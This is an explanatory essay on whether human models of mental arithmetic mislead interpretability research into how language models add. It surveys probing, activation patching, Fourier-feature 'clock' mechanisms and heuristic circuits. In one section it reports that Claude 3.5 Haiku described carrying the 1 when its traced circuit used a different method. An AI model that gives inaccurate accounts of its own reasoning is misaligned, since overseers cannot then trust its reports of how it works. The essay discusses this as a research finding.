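# Do models of human mental arithmetic mislead research on how language models add?

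## How people add, and how researchers look inside a language model

Psychologists have described several ways people do arithmetic in their heads, and most adults could work out 36 + 59 by more than one of them. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can also complete "36 + 59 =" with 95 without showing any working. They acquired whatever method they have during training, not from a programmer, so researchers must look for it inside the network.

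Many researchers start from a human strategy model, which is a psychological account of the steps a person takes to solve a sum, and treat it as a hypothesis about the network. For instance, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models follow a robust procedure, "similar to children learning vertical addition", or just memorise sums from their training text. This could be useful because it gives researchers something to look for, but it could also lead them to see a human method where there is none, or to miss whatever the network does instead.

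### Four ways to reach 95

At school, children learn to add in columns, starting from the right. To add 36 and 59, they first add 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then they add 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. The carry is the amount that passes to the next column when a column's total is ten or more.

A quicker way to do this sum is decomposition, which means splitting a sum into easier ones. Since 59 is one less than 60, a person can add 36 and 60 to get 96, then subtract 1. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, give the same trick for 48 + 25, where a person can add 50 and 25 to get 75, then subtract 2.

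*Materials count* (Schiffman and Laski, 2018) distinguishes two ways to add by counting. To solve 4 + 3, a child who "counts all" counts to 4, then to 3, then from 1 to 7, while a child who "counts on" starts from 4 and counts 5, 6, 7. For 36 + 59, counting on from 59 by ones would take 36 steps, so someone using this strategy would probably count up by tens first (69, 79, 89) and then by ones.

Retrieval means recalling a stored answer without calculating it. Hardly anyone has memorized 36 + 59 = 95, but most of the other methods use retrieval for their smaller steps. The school method needs 6 + 9 = 15 and 3 + 5 = 8, and the decomposition needs 3 + 6 = 9 for the tens. Only counting on requires no addition facts, because it uses just the order of the numbers. So one sum can involve several methods. A person can use the school method for the whole sum and retrieval within each column, or work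 out 6 + 9 as 9 + 1 + 5 if they can't recall it. The methods are easier to tell apart with small sums. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* (Cragg, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of 5 + 7, which a person can recall as 12, split into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, or count up in seven steps from 5.

The school method comes down to one short rule, which applies to every column. Let a and b be the two digits in the column, and let c be the incoming carry, which is 0 in the rightmost column. Then:

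- column digit = (a + b + c) mod 10
- outgoing carry = floor((a + b + c) / 10)

"Mod 10" is the remainder after division by ten, and "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. For 36 + 59 the rule gives:

| Column | a | b | Incoming carry | Total | Digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 | 9 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A column's raw sum is the total of its two digits before any incoming carry, here 15 for the units and 8 for the tens. A column with a raw sum of ten or more always produces a carry, and one with a raw sum of eight or less never does. A column with a raw sum of exactly nine produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. In 45 + 55, for example, the units carry into the tens, which have a raw sum of nine and so produce a carry too. Any method that gets every sum right has to handle such chains, whether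 or not any part of it could be called a carry.

### How psychologists infer a strategy they cannot see

Researchers cannot directly observe a person recalling a sum from memory or carrying a digit, so they rely on indirect evidence. In *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, Goettfried and Zamarian (2025) list response times, accuracy and people's spoken accounts as the traditional sources, and eye movements as a newer one.

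Inferences from response times assume that more steps take longer. Cragg and colleagues told 39 adults which strategy to use on sets of short sums. Retrieval took them about 0.8 seconds, decomposition 1.5 and counting 2.4. Retrieval was the least accurate, at about 90%, compared with 95% or a little more for the two slower methods. A slow answer is only limited evidence of counting, because the nine- to eleven-year-olds in the same experiment took 2.8 seconds to retrieve an answer, longer than the adults took to count.

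Comparisons between carefully matched sums are more convincing. The review *Word problems* compares 14 + 9 with 11 + 12. Both equal 23, but children and adults take longer and make more mistakes on sums like 14 + 9, where the units produce a carry, so the size of the answer cannot explain the difference. A carry can slow people considerably. In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018) found that students with low anxiety about mathematics took 5.1 seconds on sums like 54 + 63 and 6.9 seconds on sums like 59 + 63, while anxious students took 7.0 and 10.9 seconds.

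How much harder a carry makes a sum may depend on the size of the digits, however. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during addition, cites earlier work in which people found 24 + 37 easier than 17 + 39. Both sums need a carry and have answers of about the same size, but the units add up to 11 in the easier sum and 16 in the harder one. This fits the problem-size effect, a broader pattern in which people are slower and make more errors as the numbers in a sum grow, even in sums as small as 2 + 3 and 4 + 5. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the effect, and about whether adults retrieve the answers to such small sums from memory or count very fast.

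People's mistakes also suggest how they add. A person who forgets the carry in 36 + 59 answers 85, which is ten too low. In *Spatial grounding of symbolic arithmetic*, 8.8% of all answers to additions were too low by a multiple of ten, and only 2.8% were too high by such a multiple. In subtraction, 4% were too low and 6.2% too high, which fits with people sometimes forgetting to borrow. But forgotten carries are an inference from these figures, and Goettfried and Zamarian describe the same kind of result as a general tendency toward low answers in addition and high ones in subtraction.

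The most direct evidence of how people add is what they report. Ashkenazi and Najjar asked their students after each sum how they had solved it, and in 56% of trials the students said they had worked column by column, using recalled facts. They used this method less often when a sum needed a carry, while rounding the second number up, for instance, rose from 1% of trials to 12%. This complicates the evidence from response times, because the extra seconds on carry sums come partly from carrying and partly from switching methods. In *Give or Take*, which used two-digit problems, people said they had retrieved the answer to 63% of additions, counted for 24% and transformed the problem for 10%.

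It is hard to know how far to trust such reports. Two judges who sorted children's accounts for *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* agreed on 97% of them, but that only shows that the accounts were clear, not that they were true. Schiffman and Laski combined reports with what they saw and heard, such as a child counting on fingers, and classified an answer as retrieved from memory only if it came within about three seconds. This is sensible, but it means that nobody can cite the speed of those answers as independent proof that retrieval is fast.

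A language model can also report how it did a sum, but in one clear case the report did not match the steps that researchers traced inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it described the school method, including the carry.

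### What happens to a sum inside a transformer

The language models in this research are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, numbers or single characters, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Its layers then revise these lists one after another. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines three models in which each list holds 4,096 numbers. GPT-J (2021) has 28 layers, and Pythia 6.9B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) have 32 each. The numbers a network computes while processing an input are called its activations.

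Each layer contains attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the position of the "=" sign can receive information about 36 and 59. Each MLP neuron works on one position at a time and produces a single number, which is high for some inputs and low for others. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in Llama 3 8B that was strongly active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, adds one to the text and starts again.

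A transformer runs the same number of layers for an easy sum as for a hard one. Unless it writes out a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps before the answer, a hard sum takes no extra time, so researchers cannot use response time, the clue psychologists favour most. They can, however, record every activation in the model and change any of them, which no psychologist can do with a human brain.

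How a model splits numbers into tokens greatly affects what it has to do to add them. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. Qwen models and the early Llama models give each digit its own token. The token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show that Gemma does too, with the number 100 taking three tokens in Gemma and Qwen but one in Llama 3.

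So when Llama 3 completes "36 + 59 =", it writes 95 as a single token and has to settle both digits together. A model with single-digit tokens writes the 9 first, so it must account for the carry from the units before it writes the units digit. The school method works from right to left so that the carry is ready for the next column. Models with three-digit tokens also have to account for carries early when the numbers are longer. Some split numbers from the left, so 1236 becomes 123 and 6, and its columns no longer line up with those of 859. Research cited in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* found that splitting from the left hurts accuracy.

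Most studies of arithmetic inside language models have chosen models that store a whole number as one token. *All for One* (2025) depends on this property, calls such a tokenizer "cooperative", and leaves Qwen and Gemma to later work. The choice is convenient, but *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also gives a good reason for it: if a model handles digits separately even though it receives 147 as a single token, the separation must come from the network and not from the tokens. As a result, though, the best-studied models never have to write the tens digit of a two-digit answer before the units digit.

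### Probes, patching and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. To find where the answer first appears in Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and token position to pick the right answer from 1,000 possibilities. The probes could read the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, and only from about layer 16 onward.

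Activation patching goes further by changing the computation. Researchers run the model on two inputs, replace some activations from one run with those from the other, and see how the output changes. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on "226 – 68 =" and replaced one component's output with that component's output for "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 drops or that of 38 rises, the component matters for the answer. The conclusion also depends on the direction of the swap. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that putting activations from a working run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a working run shows which are necessary for it.

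The same technique can test an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the activations that represented Texas and switched on those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A human strategy model of addition makes predictions that can be tested in the same way. If a network represents the carry in 36 + 59 separately from everything else, then replacing it with the absence of a carry in 36 + 52 should change the answer from 95 to 85, without changing the final 5. This idea is formalized by causal abstraction, a framework under which a network implements an algorithm if both respond alike to matching interventions.

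With enough patching experiments, researchers can assemble a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for most of its behaviour on a task. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the network build up the answer. To check the circuit, they replaced the activation of every component outside it with an average over many arithmetic problems. The circuit kept 96% of the full model's score for the correct answer, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. They looked for the same kind of circuit in Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. A circuit shows where the arithmetic takes place but not what method the neurons use, which is where the disagreement about human strategies begins.

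### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A successful probe shows that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it or even computed it. This limitation is especially important for carries, because the digits being added already determine them. An ordinary linear probe can give each units digit a weight equal to its value, add the two weights and check whether the total exceeds nine. It would detect the carry in 36 + 59 from the digits alone, without any network.

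Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, demonstrated the problem in a small transformer that learned a different task: halve an even number, or triple an odd one and add 1. A probe read the first carry from the trained network without error, but it did equally well on a copy of the network with random weights and on the input digits alone. Probes can still be useful, but they need such comparisons. A probe could read the leading digit of the output, which depends on several input digits together, with 61% accuracy from the raw digits, 85% from the random network and over 99% from the trained one, so training had clearly made that digit easier to read.

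A network can compute information that it barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small transformers that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could read three quantities from them, including the nesting depth and which bracket was due to close next. Removing the depth information had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the network's access to the bracket due to close next ruined it. Probes can also miss information that a network uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations in the middle layers that changed the model's count when the researchers patched them, although probes could barely read the count from those activations.

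For two-digit arithmetic, Kumar and colleagues measured the gap between what probes can read from a model's activations and what affects its output. They looked for 108 quantities, including digits, carries and column totals, at five layers of GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Probes could read the quantity in 89% of cases. The researchers then tested whether the activations formed a recognisable geometric shape, whether the shape belonged to that quantity rather than a related one, and whether interfering with it changed the model's output. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases that they could put through the full procedure passed all three tests. That figure overstates the gap, because many cases failed one of the first two tests. About 42% passed the third test when it was considered alone, which is still less than half of the 89% that probes could read.

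Failed interventions also need careful interpretation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports attempts to alter a model's carry by changing its activations, none of which supported a simple account of how the model carries. The paper notes that these results do not show that the carry information is absent, because the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong place or form.

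Researchers can draw at least three conclusions about models of human strategies. One is that language models add in ways people do not, so human strategies lead researchers to look for steps the network never takes. Another is that human strategies make good first hypotheses, because they involve specific quantities, such as a carry, that experiments can confirm or rule out. A third is that human models deserve no special standing and should be tested alongside several rivals that predict different results.

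## The view that language models add in ways people do not

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models neither add in columns, as children do, nor simply recall memorised sums. Much of the argument that human strategies mislead language model researchers rests on this result. The rest draws on research on networks that represent numbers as positions on circles, and on a detailed study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

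### Many small rules instead of one method

The four models in the study were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B (both 2024), Pythia 6.9B (2023) and GPT-J (2021), none of which had extra training in arithmetic. For each of the four basic operations, the researchers used 100 problems to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, using only problems the model solved correctly. In the circuit for Llama 3 8B, the answer comes from about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP layers.

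To find out what those neurons do, the researchers plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Many of the grids had simple patterns. One neuron might be active only when the answer lies in a certain range, and another only when the first number is even. The researchers also checked which answers each neuron makes more likely. Some neurons directly promote answers that fit their pattern, while neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers instead. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics, and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

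A made-up example shows how such rules could together produce the answer to 36 + 59. Suppose one neuron promotes every answer from 90 to 99, a second promotes odd numbers and a third promotes multiples of 5. Only 95 is promoted by all three, so it gets the highest score. The real models combine many more neurons, each of which adds only a little to the right answer's score. This process doesn't have to go column by column or from right to left.

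After looking at many grids, the researchers wrote a list of rules and used a program to match neurons to them. A neuron counted as following a rule if there was enough overlap between the problems the rule covers and the problems on which the neuron helped most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. That figure is not very impressive on its own, because a long enough list of rules would fit almost any neuron.

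The researchers got better evidence by switching neurons off. They first switched off all the neurons that followed one rule, such as "the first number is even". On problems the rule covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Most answers were still correct, partly because other rules also cover each problem. So the researchers then took one problem at a time and switched off neurons from all the rules that covered it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero. If the model had a working column method elsewhere in the network, accuracy should have fallen less.

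Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could also check whether it had once used another method. They went back as far as step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. The heuristics built up gradually from there, and removing them ruined the model's accuracy at every stage, so the researchers saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

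The model's mistakes also don't look like forgotten carries. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, though they had expected that it might fail on problems that too few heuristics covered. The correct answer had slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong. When a person answers 85 to 36 + 59, a teacher can point to the step that went wrong. The model's mistakes may have no such step and may instead come from many small contributions that add up to too little support for the correct answer.

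There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the researchers chose the rules themselves by looking for patterns a person could recognise, and they name this as a limitation: "we often impose human abstractions onto models". A neuron that promotes answers ending in 5 follows one of their rules, but it would fit just as well into the units column of the school method. We therefore can't rule out a column method by calling the neuron a "heuristic", and the argument depends on how the neurons work together. Second, all four models receive a number such as 226 as a single token, while the school method needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with single-digit tokens might lead to a different conclusion.

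### The same sums in words and in code

Models might also use a collection of rules only for bare problems like "226 – 68 =". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B) by writing the same problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. The format greatly affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of multiplications written as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

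The researchers identified the most important neurons separately for each format and then looked for overlap. The overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as they added less important ones. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' performance in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer in the later layers preserved nearly all the performance.

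They then took problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one circuit for all three formats and sometimes fails to activate it properly.

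This is good evidence that the neurons matter outside bare sums, but weaker evidence about the method they carry out. The copied activations came from a run on the same two numbers, and from layers where the answer was already forming, so copying them could repair the failed run whether the model had reached the answer by heuristics, by adding column by column or in some other way.

The evidence that the shared neurons do the same job in each format is also weaker than the evidence that they are the same neurons. The researchers labeled these neurons by the kinds of rule they followed. Only 54% of the neurons for addition had exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. This test is strict because one neuron can have several labels, all of which must match. A measure that gives credit for partial agreement was 0.75 out of 1 for addition.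 Even so, many neurons seem to respond to somewhat different patterns when the same sum appears in a sentence.

### Adding by turning a dial

Other researchers have studied how networks represent numbers. A Fourier feature is a part of a number's representation that repeats with a fixed period, like a dial with one hand. On a dial with a period of 10, each step up by one turns the hand by 36°, so it returns to the top after ten steps. The hand points to 216° for 6, 36 and 106, and to 324° for 59.

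Adding on this dial means turning the hand through both angles. The total is 216° + 324° = 540°, which is a full turn plus 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. The full turn corresponds to the ten that a child would carry to the next column. The dial doesn't show it, so the tens digit has to come from somewhere else, such as a slower dial.

| Period of the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
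|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the slowest dial, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial with a period of 10, they are 36° apart. A network with imprecise activations can therefore use the fast dials for the exact last digit and the slow one for the approximate size, which is enough to choose between 95 and 195.

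Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found addition of this kind in a tiny transformer. It had one layer, and its only task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all of the others right. It worked as follows:

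1. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w sets the speed of the dial.
2. It combines the two numbers with rules from trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) – sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b – c)), which is highest when c is correct.
4. It repeats this on five dials with different speeds and adds up the scores.

The network needs several dials because the scores on any one of them fall only gradually on either side of the peak. When the network adds the scores from all five dials, they all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel out elsewhere.

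Nanda and colleagues had unusually strong evidence for this account. The formula in the third step, summed over the five dials, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five speeds from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. Children are not taught to add with cosines, and a researcher who had looked only for carries would have missed this method. But the network's task wraps around, so that 112 + 1 gives 0, and circles suit it especially well. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a network that does it has no such reason to use circles.

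### Dials in language models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found similar features in a model that does ordinary addition. They trained GPT-2 XL (2019), which has 48 layers, further on sums of numbers up to 260 until it was 99.7% accurate. They then read off the model's best guess at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the guess was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. The model then refined this estimate. For 15 + 93 = 108, one layer favoured all even numbers, and a later one favoured numbers ending in 8.

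The researchers then removed either the slow or the fast Fourier features from parts of the network. Without the slow features in the MLP layers, the model's accuracy fell to 36%, and its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the fast features in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. So the model has one process for the size of the answer and another for its last digit, and researchers can damage either while leaving the other largely intact. This is hard to reconcile with the school method, in which the tens digit depends on whether the units column produces a carry.

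The Fourier features seem to come from the text the model first trained on. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition from scratch, it reached 94% accuracy and showed no Fourier features, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached 54% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it the number representations of a model already trained on ordinary text.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence for larger models is less convincing. When GPT-J made a mistake in addition, the error was a multiple of ten 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023), it always was. Zhou and colleagues take this as a hint that these models also use Fourier features, but a person who forgets a carry is also wrong by ten, so the pattern fits the school method equally well. The direction of the errors would be more informative, since forgotten carries make answers too low, while a poor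 estimate could be too high or too low, but their figures give only the size of the errors. They also found Fourier features inside GPT-J and Phi-2 (2023), but they could not look inside GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a fuller account of three models that had no special training in addition. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was 80.5% accurate, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) 98%. The researchers described each number by its position on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line, where larger numbers lie further along. They call this representation a generalised helix, because a point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix.

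To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with the first number changed, then patched in the activations for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.3. Patching in an artificial version of those activations, built from only the nine values that describe the helix, raised it by 7.2, and a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result does not come merely from fitting a flexible curve.

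According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, a name other researchers had given to the method in Nanda's network.

The middle stage is the least certain. The researchers showed that two helices go in and the helix of the sum comes out, but they could not isolate the calculation in between. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric rules like those in Nanda's network. But a large set of lookup rules could produce the same output, so their results don't yet show that the model adds by rotation. They also found that the helix of the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and suggest that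 the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods working together.

Human assumptions also influenced the choice of dials. The dials with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out clearly in the data, but Kantamneni and Tegmark included the one with a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches 95

The neurons of a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second, more readable network to imitate the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). This second network has 30 million units, called features, many of which respond to a single recognisable thing. They can then draw a graph showing which features contributed to an answer and how those features influenced one another. To see what a feature does when the model adds, they recorded its activity on all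 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. On one, features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for the exact last digits activate one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates "the sum ends in 5". The two paths combine to give 95.

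A language model can find a sum from a rough estimate and the correct last digit, without a separate step for the carry. For 36 + 59, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is the correct sum. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this method always works when the estimate is off by less than 5. Here, any estimate between 90 and 100 would do, while an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, the same answer that a person gives after forgetting the carry.

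However, the estimate has to reflect the units to some extent. Suppose the rough path used only the tens digits, 3 and 5. The sum would then be 80 plus anything from 0 to 18, and knowing that it ends in 5 would still leave both 85 and 95. Choosing between them means deciding whether the units add up to ten or more, which is what a carry records. The features in Haiku's rough path respond to the approximate size of the full numbers, so the estimate can reflect that the units are large. The model may therefore never represent the carry separately, which would fit with researchers' failed attempts to control one in another model, but its answer still has to depend on the information a carry contains.

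Part of this circuit resembles the way people add. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku has memorised the addition table for single digits, "like many people do", and uses it for 6 + 9. This is close to what psychologists call retrieval. The less familiar part is that the model estimates the size of the sum while it works out the units, rather than afterwards.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model has to give the year of publication in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. In another case, the feature helped predict times in a table of astronomical measurements. These examples show that Haiku has more than a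 memorised answer to 36 + 59, and that the last-digit path affects what the model writes.

### Why the model said it had carried the 1

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method, but its circuit uses a different one. They traced the answer again in that longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

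Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and most people who explain addition describe carrying. It learned to add as training adjusted its internal calculations to improve its answers, a process that did not require those calculations to match the explanations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, offers the same explanation only as something that "may" account for what the model said.

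This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. Someone could test it by training two models on texts that explain addition differently, then checking whether the models' descriptions differed while their circuits were the same. The evidence so far is one conversation about one sum, but it shows why research on people does not transfer easily to language models. A psychologist who sorted Haiku's account the way researchers sort children's accounts would have recorded column addition with a carry, and two judges would probably have agreed on it.

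### When do heuristics become an algorithm?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, and a paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark both study GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. Both describe parts of the network that respond to the size of a number and others that respond to its remainder, which combine to produce the answer. The findings are therefore closer than they sound from the first paper's title and from Kantamneni and Tegmark's conclusion that language models learn "complex mathematical algorithms". Nikankin and colleagues see Fourier features as one part of a wider mixture of rules.

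Some of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". Finding the last digit, estimating the sum, and choosing the nearest number with that last digit is a definite procedure, and it gives the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough. By that standard, Haiku's circuit for 36 + 59 is an algorithm, even though each part looks like a heuristic.

Adding with last digits and an estimate differs from the school method in how it handles longer numbers. The sum of 36,412 and 59,183 is 95,595. A model that computed only the last digit exactly would need an estimate within 5 of that, an error of about one part in 19,000. With the last two digits, the estimate could be off by almost 50, but the model would need more such features as the numbers grew. The school method uses the same rule for every column. A model that uses only last digits and estimates should therefore become less reliable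 with larger numbers unless it learns something extra.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) make a similar point about Nanda's network in *Arithmetic with Language Models*. They warn that the word "algorithm" should be used carefully here, because the network only approximates the equations and works for only one divisor, 113. Someone who understood the equations could use another divisor, but the network would have to be retrained.

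Maltoni and Ferrara also trained a small transformer to add binary numbers from 0 to 127. They considered whether it manipulated the digits one by one with carries, as a computer's processor does, or converted each string of digits into an internal value, calculated with the values and converted the result back. Their experiments favoured the second explanation, even though the network read and wrote the rightmost digit first, the order that suits carrying best. The evidence consists largely of correlations between internal activations and the values of the numbers, although they also found that removing the information about value made the network's answers worse.

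A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it has an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the errors of Llama 3 8B with the reliability of a true algorithm. But people who use the school method also make mistakes, and that doesn't mean they have no method. It is more useful to ask whether a model applies the same procedure to new kinds of problem.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B adds hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, a network could in principle add modulo 12 and get February in one step. Llama instead appears to do ordinary base-ten addition with Fourier features, getting 8 + 6 = 14, and then convert 14 into the second month. The researchers traced this addition to 28 neurons. Llama reuses the mechanism for several purposes, so it looks more like a general procedure than "bag of heuristics" suggests. A person might well use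 the same steps, though the study covers only one model and three kinds of quantity.

There is also no single non-human method for researchers to look for. Small networks can learn clearly different mechanisms for the same modular addition when researchers change the training settings, according to work discussed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). That paper looks for a common description that would cover them all. Expecting every model to use the Clock algorithm could mislead a researcher in much the same way as expecting every model to carry.

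### How much the graphs leave out

The graph for 36 + 59 shows only part of Haiku's computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The second network imitates Haiku imperfectly and doesn't explain why the attention heads move information as they do. The researchers then simplify the graph by removing weak connections and grouping similar features by hand.

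These gaps weaken some claims more than others. The experiment with *Polymer* changed the activations of Haiku itself, so it is good evidence that the last-digit path is real. The graph shows no carry, but that is much weaker evidence that Haiku doesn't compute one, because the method could have missed it. The circuits of Nikankin and colleagues are more complete by their own measure, but a circuit that keeps 96% of a model's score can still contain a step that nobody has recognised.

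*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* takes this objection further. It argues that the carry is an essential part of the algorithm for addition, so circuits without one may not be the only circuits that fit the evidence, and may not reflect what the model is doing. The concern about other circuits is fair, since none of these studies shows that its own account is the only one that works. But treating the carry as essential is an example of the bias this view warns about, because it mistakes a step in the school method for a requirement of addition. The dials and the nearest-number procedure both produce correct sums without a separate carry, so the lack of one is no reason in itself to doubt a circuit.

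The results may also depend on what the models had to learn. Every language model in these studies dates from 2024 or earlier, and those whose tokenization is known represent a two-digit number as a single token. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires long sums, so a model can do well with estimates and last digits. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that such models never had to learn a systematic carry. It describes a small transformer that developed an explicit carry after training on multiplication in a suitable format.

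## The view that human strategies are good first hypotheses

A model must account for carries to get long sums exactly right, whatever method it uses. Researchers who start from human strategies rely heavily on this fact. They think column sums and carries are part of how base-ten addition works, so it makes sense to look for them first and revise the hypothesis when a test fails.

### What exact addition requires

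To choose between 85 and 95 for 36 + 59, any system has to respond to whether the units add up to ten or more. The same applies to every column of a longer sum. If a column contains the digits a and b, and the correct answer digit is d, the incoming carry is:

- c = (d – a – b) mod 10

The carry into a column is the answer's digit in that column minus the two digits being added, mod 10. For the tens column of 36 + 59 = 95, the carry is (9 − 3 − 5) mod 10 = 1. Since the problem and its correct answer determine the carry, a system must somehow take account of it to produce correct answers.

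This argument has some force even for models that make mistakes. The units digits produce a carry in 45% of sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A model that ignored this carry would get those sums wrong, but GPT-J gets only about 20% of two-digit sums wrong.

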